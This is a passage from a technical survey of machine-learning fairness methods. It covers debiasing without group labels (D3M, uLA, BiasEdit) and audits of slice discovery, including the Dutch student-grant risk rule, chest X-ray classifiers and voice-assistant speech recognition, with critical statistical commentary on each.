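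*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh et al., 2024) removes training examples instead of reweighting groups. It estimates how much each training example helps or hurts the classifier on each validation example, then removes those that hurt the worst groups most. Auto-D3M, the version without group labels, finds pseudo-groups by looking for validation examples that depend on unusual parts of the training set. It uses the main direction in which these dependencies vary and always puts 35% of each class into the weaker pseudo-group. The method takes a lot of compute because estimating the dependencies requires training 100 extra models, each on half the data.

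A fixed 35% is a poor fit for CelebA. In the data that Stromberg and colleagues used for retraining, men made up about 6% of the blond people. With a similar mix, no more than 17% of Auto-D3M's weaker blond pseudo-group could be men. Even so, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.9% to 83.8%. Low precision seems to matter less here than in Kumar's resampling, probably because the pseudo-group only helps decide which training examples to remove, so examples wrongly included in it don't take up training draws. True group labels for the validation data still helped, and with them D3M reached 90.0% on CelebA and 87.2% on Waterbirds.

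Tsirigotis and colleagues' method, uLA, also replaces the group labels in validation. It pretrains a network on the images without class labels and fits only a simple classifier on top, which tends to rely on the shortcut. It then groups the validation images by their true class and this classifier's prediction, and uses accuracy on these groups as a substitute for accuracy on the true groups.

They tested the rule on corrupted photographs of ten kinds of object, with 1% minority examples. Across many settings, the substitute score correlated at 0.82 with the true accuracy averaged over groups. The correlation was 0.69 when the biased classifier was trained in the usual supervised way. A supervised network may fit the entire training set, including the minority examples. The cells then no longer separate the groups, and the score becomes ordinary validation accuracy.

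A user without group labels also doesn't know whether there is anything to correct. Lee and colleagues tested three debiasing methods that train without group labels, including Learning from Failure and BiasEnsemble, on data with different shares of minority examples. When minority examples made up 0.5% of Colored MNIST, ordinary training reached 34.6% accuracy on balanced test data, and the three methods reached 60% to 67%. When they made up 20%, all three methods did worse than ordinary training on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and a set of faces. On the faces, ordinary training reached 95.5% accuracy and the three methods reached 83.6% to 91.0%. Lee and colleagues used group labels to choose the settings, so a user without group labels might get even lower accuracy.

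### When combinations are missing

Reweighting can't help a group with no training examples, because any weight multiplied by zero is zero. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested this with photographs of a robot arm holding a coloured object. The task is to recognise the object's shape. The training data contained every shape and all six colours, but each shape appeared in only two to five of the colours. In the test data, all combinations were equally common:

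| Colours per shape in training | Share of combinations seen | Ordinary training | Group DRO, true groups | Just Train Twice | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

Ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice scored about the same as a classifier that is always right on the combinations seen in training and always wrong on the others. Even true group labels didn't help. Group labels in validation wouldn't have helped either, because the validation data was missing the same combinations.

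uLA did far better, but not because it had identified the groups. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute the improvement to the pretraining. The same correction with true colour labels did much better than uLA, so the biased classifier had recovered the colours poorly.

One can also try to create the missing examples. *BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to list what each training image shows, then looks for the word most informative about each class. On Waterbirds, the words were "water" for waterbirds and "forest" for landbirds. An image-editing model then changes the background behind a bird, or turns the bird into one of the other class. A classifier trains on both the original and edited images.

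They tested BiasEdit on training data with no minority examples at all and reported the results under two selection rules. One chooses the model by accuracy on validation data drawn from the biased training set. The other chooses it by accuracy on the minority examples in the test set, which, according to Seo and colleagues, is what several earlier papers did. SelecMix, one of the competing methods, blends pairs of training images. The table shows accuracy on minority examples in Waterbirds, then on majority examples:

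| Method | Chosen on biased validation data | Chosen on minority test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 21.7% / 95.1% | 34.2% / 93.7% |
| Learning from Failure with BiasEnsemble | 63.1% / 48.4% | 75.0% / 38.2% |
| SelecMix | 54.7% / 84.2% | 83.7% / 27.9% |
| BiasEdit | 58.3% / 91.5% | 69.0% / 83.1% |

The selection rule alone raises SelecMix's minority accuracy by 29 points and moves it from third place to first. But its majority accuracy falls sharply, so the chosen network has probably learned to use the background in reverse. Reporting only minority accuracy would make this look like a success.

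BiasEdit has the best average over majority and minority examples under both rules, although BiasEnsemble does better on the minority alone. The images and class numbers alone don't show whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. BiasEdit gets this information from the class name, which it uses to exclude words that describe the class before it looks for a spurious feature. This requires meaningful class names and a spurious feature that a vision-language model can put into words.

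## Audits of real decisions and clinical images

Unlike benchmarks such as Waterbirds, audits of real decisions rarely come with a known set of groups that a detector should find. The audit of the Dutch student-grant rule is an exception, because Holstege and colleagues could use official statistics on students' origins to check the clusters that HBAC had found without those statistics.

### The student-grant rule

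Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch Executive Agency for Education (DUO) checked whether students with a grant for living away from their parents really lived at their stated address. A simple rule gave each student a risk score based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address:

$$\text{score}=R_1\times(R_2+R_3).$$

$R_1$ ranged from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for students on the lowest vocational courses. $R_2$ came from a table of age and distance, and $R_3$ added points for some students over 20, depending on when they registered their move. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. An 18-year-old on the lowest vocational course who lived less than a kilometre from home scored 1.2 × 100 = 120. A 22-year-old university student who lived more than 50 kilometres away scored 0.8 × 15 = 12.

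DUO staff then chose by hand whom to investigate. After journalists reported that the investigations mostly affected students with a migration background, the government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. It also announced €61 million in compensation.

Holstege and colleagues ran HBAC on the 214,599 students of 2014 whose distance from home was known. They gave it the rule's three inputs and used the high-risk rating as the bias metric. It returned three clusters:

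| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students far from home |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students close to home |

A student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. The auditors did not have this information for individual students. Statistics Netherlands supplied the share of students with this background for each combination of education, age and distance, and the auditors averaged these shares over each cluster.

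The differences also appeared among the 20% of students reserved for testing, where the rule rated 49.5% of cluster 3 and 14.0% of everyone else as high risk. For 2019, when most grant recipients were vocational students, HBAC returned only two clusters. The rule rated 46% of the first and 17% of the second as high risk, and an estimated 36% of the first and 14% of the second had a non-European migration background.

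### What the clusters add to the rule

Some difference between the clusters was to be expected, because HBAC grouped students by the same three facts that the rule used to score them. Almost any split by distance from home would have produced unequal rates. The test on reserved students rules out chance, which was already an unlikely explanation. Anyone with DUO's scoring table could have seen which students it rated as high risk. HBAC would be more useful to an auditor who can see an agency's decisions but not its rule.

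The worst cluster also depended on the settings. An earlier run for the official audit, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), used the same method with a minimum of 25,000 students per cluster. (Algorithm Audit is a Dutch foundation that tests algorithms, and several of Holstege's co-authors work there.) The worst cluster then had 27,196 members, and the rule rated 53% of them as high risk. All the members were on the higher vocational courses, so the cluster left out every student on the lowest vocational courses, although those students had the highest value of $R_1$ and 63% of them had a non-European migration background.

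The clusters also can't show which of the three inputs causes the ethnic disparity. Education and distance caused it, while scoring by age reduced it, because the rule gave young students higher scores and students with a non-European migration background were older on average. Algorithm Audit needed the official statistics to find this out. An auditor who had only the clusters might blame age, because cluster 3 contains more 15- to 18-year-olds than average.

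### The worst cluster as a demographic label

Suppose an auditor had treated membership of cluster 3 as a label for non-European migration background. Its precision would have been about 41%, compared with 19% for picking students at random. Its recall would have been

$$\frac{0.41\times 35{,}042}{0.41\times 35{,}042+0.17\times 123{,}203+0.10\times 56{,}354}\approx 35\%.$$

Nearly two thirds of the students with a non-European migration background were in the other two clusters.

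The size of the gap would also have been wrong. The official counts for each risk level imply that the rule rated about 37% of students with a non-European background as high risk, and 16% of the others. The true gap was about 21 percentage points, while the gap between cluster 3 and everyone else was 35. If the cluster's mistakes had been random, the measured gap would have been only 5 or 6 points. The cluster overstates the gap because it groups students by the facts that determine the rating.

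Even so, the clusters don't account for much of the disparity. If the rule had applied each cluster's average rate to everyone in it, the gap by migration background would have been about 10 points. The other 11 points come from differences within the clusters.

### Students and decisions outside the audit

The clustering left out 34,050 students whose distance from home was unknown. The rule gave them a score of zero, and DUO treated them as low priority. About 38% of them had a non-European migration background, and their distance was often unknown because the parents of refugees and other immigrants had no known address. These students made up about a quarter of all students with such a background.

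In 2019, leaving these students out changed the conclusion. Among students with a known distance, the rule rated about 48% of those with a non-European background as high risk and 34% of the others. Including students with an unknown distance changes the rates to 29% and 30%. Algorithm Audit likewise reports that students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk in 2019, compared with 2.0 times in 2014. Whether the rule disadvantaged the group in 2019 depends on whether a score of zero counts as a rating.

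The rule was also only one step in DUO's process. In 2014, students with a non-European background made up 22% of grant recipients and 36% of those rated high risk, but 63% of those selected by hand for a check. They were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. If selection had depended only on the risk level, they would have been about 1.7 times as likely to be selected as all other students. Most of the disparity therefore arose after the step that HBAC examined.

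Clustering the hand selections by the same three inputs would have missed much of this, because it can't separate students who match on education, age and distance. Staff also considered whether a student was registered with relatives and how many people lived at an address, and their instructions excluded student housing from home visits. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the statistics office said it could not determine whether the officials were prejudiced.

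### Why the audit did not measure errors

True outcomes were too scarce for HBAC to use errors as its metric, so the audit tested only demographic parity. The few known outcomes also came from students whom DUO had reviewed by hand.

Measuring errors on such a selected group can be misleading. According to Algorithm Audit's counts for 2014, home visits found misuse by about 60% of the visited students with a non-European background and 17% of the other visited students. Judged by the visits alone, DUO's suspicions look more accurate for students with a non-European background. But these students were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to receive a visit that found no misuse.

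The findings of misuse are also uncertain. Erasmus Magazine reports that DUO sometimes withdrew a grant on the basis of a few conversations with neighbours, and that it lost one in four of the court cases that students brought. Algorithm Audit concludes that the data can't show whether one group misused the grant more often, because the checks were too unevenly distributed and the random sample was too small. If a detector used such findings as true labels, its results would be uncertain too.

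### Fifteen slices of chest X-rays

Bissoto and colleagues audited a classifier that recognises an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. The dataset has unusually detailed records, so they could compare automatically discovered slices with groups defined by sex, age, race, body mass index (BMI), other diseases and the way the image was taken. They used 22,263 validation images to fit the version of Domino that works without class labels, then assigned 22,281 test images to its 15 slices.

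Sensitivity is the share of patients with an enlarged heart whom the classifier detects, and specificity is the share of patients without one whom it correctly clears. These ranges come from the study's tables (the abstract gives slightly narrower ranges for accuracy):

| | All test images | 17 recorded groups | 15 discovered slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 80–95% | 61–92% |
| Sensitivity | 47% | 39–60% | 10–98% |
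| AUC | 0.86 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.67–0.89 |
| Groups with significantly different accuracy | – | 8 | 11 |
| Groups with significantly different sensitivity | – | 6 | 7 |

Each test compared one group with all other images, using a Bonferroni correction. Most of the significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the slices came from separate validation data.

Bissoto and colleagues conclude that discovered slices reveal larger performance gaps than recorded groups do. These gaps would probably appear again on new images, but much of their size comes from differences in disease prevalence. Prevalence ranged from 8% to 61% across the slices, compared with 10% to 24% across the recorded groups. A classifier with 47% sensitivity and 94% specificity in every slice would have an accuracy of 90% at the lowest prevalence and 65% at the highest, which covers most of the observed range.

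### Slices defined by the classifier's answers

Bissoto and colleagues point out that sensitivity and AUC, which do not depend on how common a disease is, also varied. But both depend on which predictions end up in a slice, and this version of Domino uses the classifier's predictions to form slices.

In a slice that contains only positive predictions, sensitivity is 100% because every patient with the disease counts as detected, and specificity is zero because every patient without it is a false alarm. Accuracy equals the share of the slice's patients who have the disease. This is true of any classifier that makes some false alarms, however good it is.

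The slice with the lowest accuracy, A5, is almost exactly like this. Its sensitivity is 98%, its specificity is 2% and its accuracy is 61%, and the disease is present in 61% of its images. Bissoto and colleagues describe it only as "positive preds". Judging from the figures for the whole test set, about 58% of all the classifier's positive predictions are correct, so those in A5 are no less reliable than average.

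A5 was also the only slice whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other images. This is weak evidence of a separate problem, because AUC tends to fall when it is computed only on images with similar scores. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a system could warn doctors when a new patient is assigned to a slice with low accuracy. For A5, that would mean warnings about a large share of the patients whom the classifier classifies as ill.

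The opposite happens in slices made up mostly of negative predictions. Slice A0, which contains many men with a high BMI, has a sensitivity of 10%. Bissoto and colleagues propose sending patients with these characteristics to a doctor for manual assessment. But in the recorded groups, sensitivity was 48% for men and 47% for patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as for everyone. The patients with a high BMI whose enlarged hearts the classifier detected may be in other slices. The recorded groups don't combine sex and BMI, so anyone acting on the proposal would first have to measure sensitivity for all men with a high BMI.

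Their second example has the same problem. When they repeated the analysis with embeddings from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text, one slice of mostly older patients had a sensitivity of 17%, compared with 45% for all patients over 60.

### Slices that nobody could explain

Bissoto and colleagues described the slices by looking for recorded properties that were clearly more or less common inside a slice than outside it. The strongest associations were with how the image was taken, such as from the front or the side. Yet the classifier was 87% accurate on both frontal and side views. A slice can therefore have a clear visual theme that doesn't explain its errors, as in the user study with COCO photographs.

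The descriptions of seven of the 15 slices include the word "unknown", and for one of them, A6, that is the whole description. Two slices have the same description, "support devices, unknown", but sensitivities of 39% and 15%. The difference may have a cause that nobody recorded, such as the patient's position. It could also be partly chance, because the 95% interval for the first slice extends 18 points in either direction, and this pair stands out among many possible pairs.

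The descriptions also depended on the embedding model. None of the slices found with ordinary CLIP was linked to lung disease, but four of those found with BiomedCLIP were. Slice accuracies were similar for the two models, ranging from 61% to 94% with BiomedCLIP, and its worst slice again consisted mostly of positive predictions. Both models produced a slice with many pacemakers, so that slice is a better candidate for follow-up than one that appeared with only one model.

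The classifier's sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 47% overall, and its specificity was 89% for Black patients and 94% overall. It found a larger share of the enlarged hearts among Black patients but also raised false alarms more often. Pacific Islander was the only racial or ethnic category significantly associated with a slice, so an audit that used only the slices, without the recorded groups, could have missed the difference for Black patients.

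### Debiasing with the pacemaker slice

Bissoto and colleagues also tested whether a slice could replace hand-made labels in debiasing. They chose slice A10, which had the second-lowest accuracy (76%) and contained many patients with pacemakers. They then trained a new classifier with group DRO, using membership in A10 as the group label. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. They used the pacemaker labels only for this evaluation, not for training or model selection.

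The evaluation was small, however, because the pacemaker annotations covered only 200 test images. Even if all 200 showed a pacemaker and half showed an enlarged heart, the standard error of a balanced accuracy of 70% would be

$$\frac12\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}+\frac{0.7\times0.3}{100}}\approx 3.2\text{ points},$$

the same size as the improvement. If only 30 of the 200 patients had an enlarged heart, roughly the share in the whole test set, the standard error would be 4.5 points.

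Testing both classifiers on the same images makes the comparison more precise, because the two will agree on most images. If the classes are the same size, a gain of 3.2 points means about six more correct images. If the new classifier corrected 13 mistakes and made seven new ones, the p-value would be about 0.26, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. Bissoto and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and report no comparison with group DRO on a random slice of the same size.

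It is also unclear whether there was a gap to close. The original classifier's balanced accuracy was 70% on both pacemaker cases and the whole test set. In A10 itself, sensitivity was 77% and specificity 76%, so balanced accuracy was above the overall 70%, and the AUC of 0.87 was slightly above the overall 0.86. A10 ranked near the bottom only by plain accuracy, which depends on how common the disease is. Someone choosing a slice for debiasing should therefore rank slices by the measure they want to improve.

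### Testing an explanation by hand

Looking for an image property that the detector didn't use directly can provide stronger evidence. *Slicing Through Bias* did this for two conditions on chest X-rays. Its detector clusters patients with and without the condition separately and ranks the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the classifier's predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1).

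For pneumothorax, the worst slice of patients with the disease contained fewer chest drains than average, and the best slice contained more. The pattern was reversed for patients without the disease, as expected if the classifier treats a drain as a sign of pneumothorax. The classifier was also more confident that the disease was present when the image showed a drain, in both datasets, for both sexes, and for patients with and without the disease.

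The proportion of patients with drains differed by sex. In one dataset, 49.5% of men with pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 42.8% of women. In the other, the main difference was among patients without pneumothorax, where 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one. A classifier that used drains as a shortcut could therefore produce a sex gap without relying on sex itself, and the gap disappeared when the researchers balanced the drains. They note that differences in other diseases could still explain part of the gap.

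The detector had rediscovered a shortcut that was already known. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it led to a new hypothesis. The researchers looked at the best and worst slices and suspected that the classifier relied on the cables of heart monitors (ECG cables). They then labelled 100 random images from each slice:

| Patients | ECG cables in the best slice | ECG cables in the worst slice |
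|---|---|---|
| With atelectasis | 99% | 50% |
| Without atelectasis | 10% | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be sampling error, and finding them took only 400 labels. The pattern fits a classifier that treats cables as a sign of atelectasis. But the people who labelled the images were not medical experts, and patients who need heart monitoring may differ from others in many ways. The researchers report no test for atelectasis with balanced cables, like the one they did with drains, so the cable explanation for the sex gap remains a hypothesis.

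### Speakers a voice assistant misunderstands

*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), a study by Amazon researchers, compares two ways of finding speakers whose speech a commercial voice assistant recognizes poorly. One method clusters recordings from the assistant. The other uses US census data to select ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents share a demographic attribute. The researchers chose the attribute with the largest gap in the system's confidence.

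The other way used only the speakers' voices. A neural network turned recordings of the word that wakes the assistant into embeddings, and k-means sorted the speakers into 50 clusters. The researchers ranked the clusters by the speech recogniser's average confidence, which doesn't require human transcription, and took the lowest 10%.

On transcribed recordings, they then compared word error rates, which measure how many words the system gets wrong:

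| Speakers found by | Share of speakers | Word error rate compared with everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code | 0.8% | 41.7% higher |
| Voice cluster | 10% | 65.0% higher |

Voice clustering therefore found a larger group with a larger gap, although the two results come from different datasets. Both methods also selected speakers for low confidence, so both should show some gap. Part of the gap may come from the transcripts, because human transcribers disagreed more often about the badly understood speakers. In the voice clusters, two transcribers disagreed on 26.7% of these speakers' recordings and 20.0% of the others.

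Dheram and colleagues did not analyze who these 10% of speakers were. They consider it a strength that the method can find disparities that don't match any familiar category. Finding such disparities may be enough for a company that wants to improve its system, but it would not be enough to show discrimination against a particular group or to warn the people affected.

They also tested corrections, but only for the ZIP-code group. In the model they tried to improve, this group's word error rate was initially 56.3% higher than other speakers'. Training on more of the group's recordings reduced the difference to 46.2%, and giving the model each speaker's group membership reduced it to 38.5%. Doing both reduced it to 40.0%. In all three cases, the error rate for other speakers rose by a relative 1.6%.

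The researchers suspected that the two corrections did not work well together because ZIP codes were too crude a proxy for the group. They trained a classifier to recognise the group from speech alone, and at a confidence threshold of 0.75 it accepted only 40% of the recordings from the selected ZIP codes. This is only a rough estimate of the proxy's precision, because it depends on the threshold and the classifier had learned from the ZIP codes.

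*Improving Fairness and Robustness in End-to-End Speech Recognition through unsupervised clustering* (2023) clusters recordings with a speaker-identification model, then trains a speech recogniser with each recording's cluster number as an extra input. A cluster doesn't have to match a demographic group to be useful here, as long as its number helps the system recognise the words.
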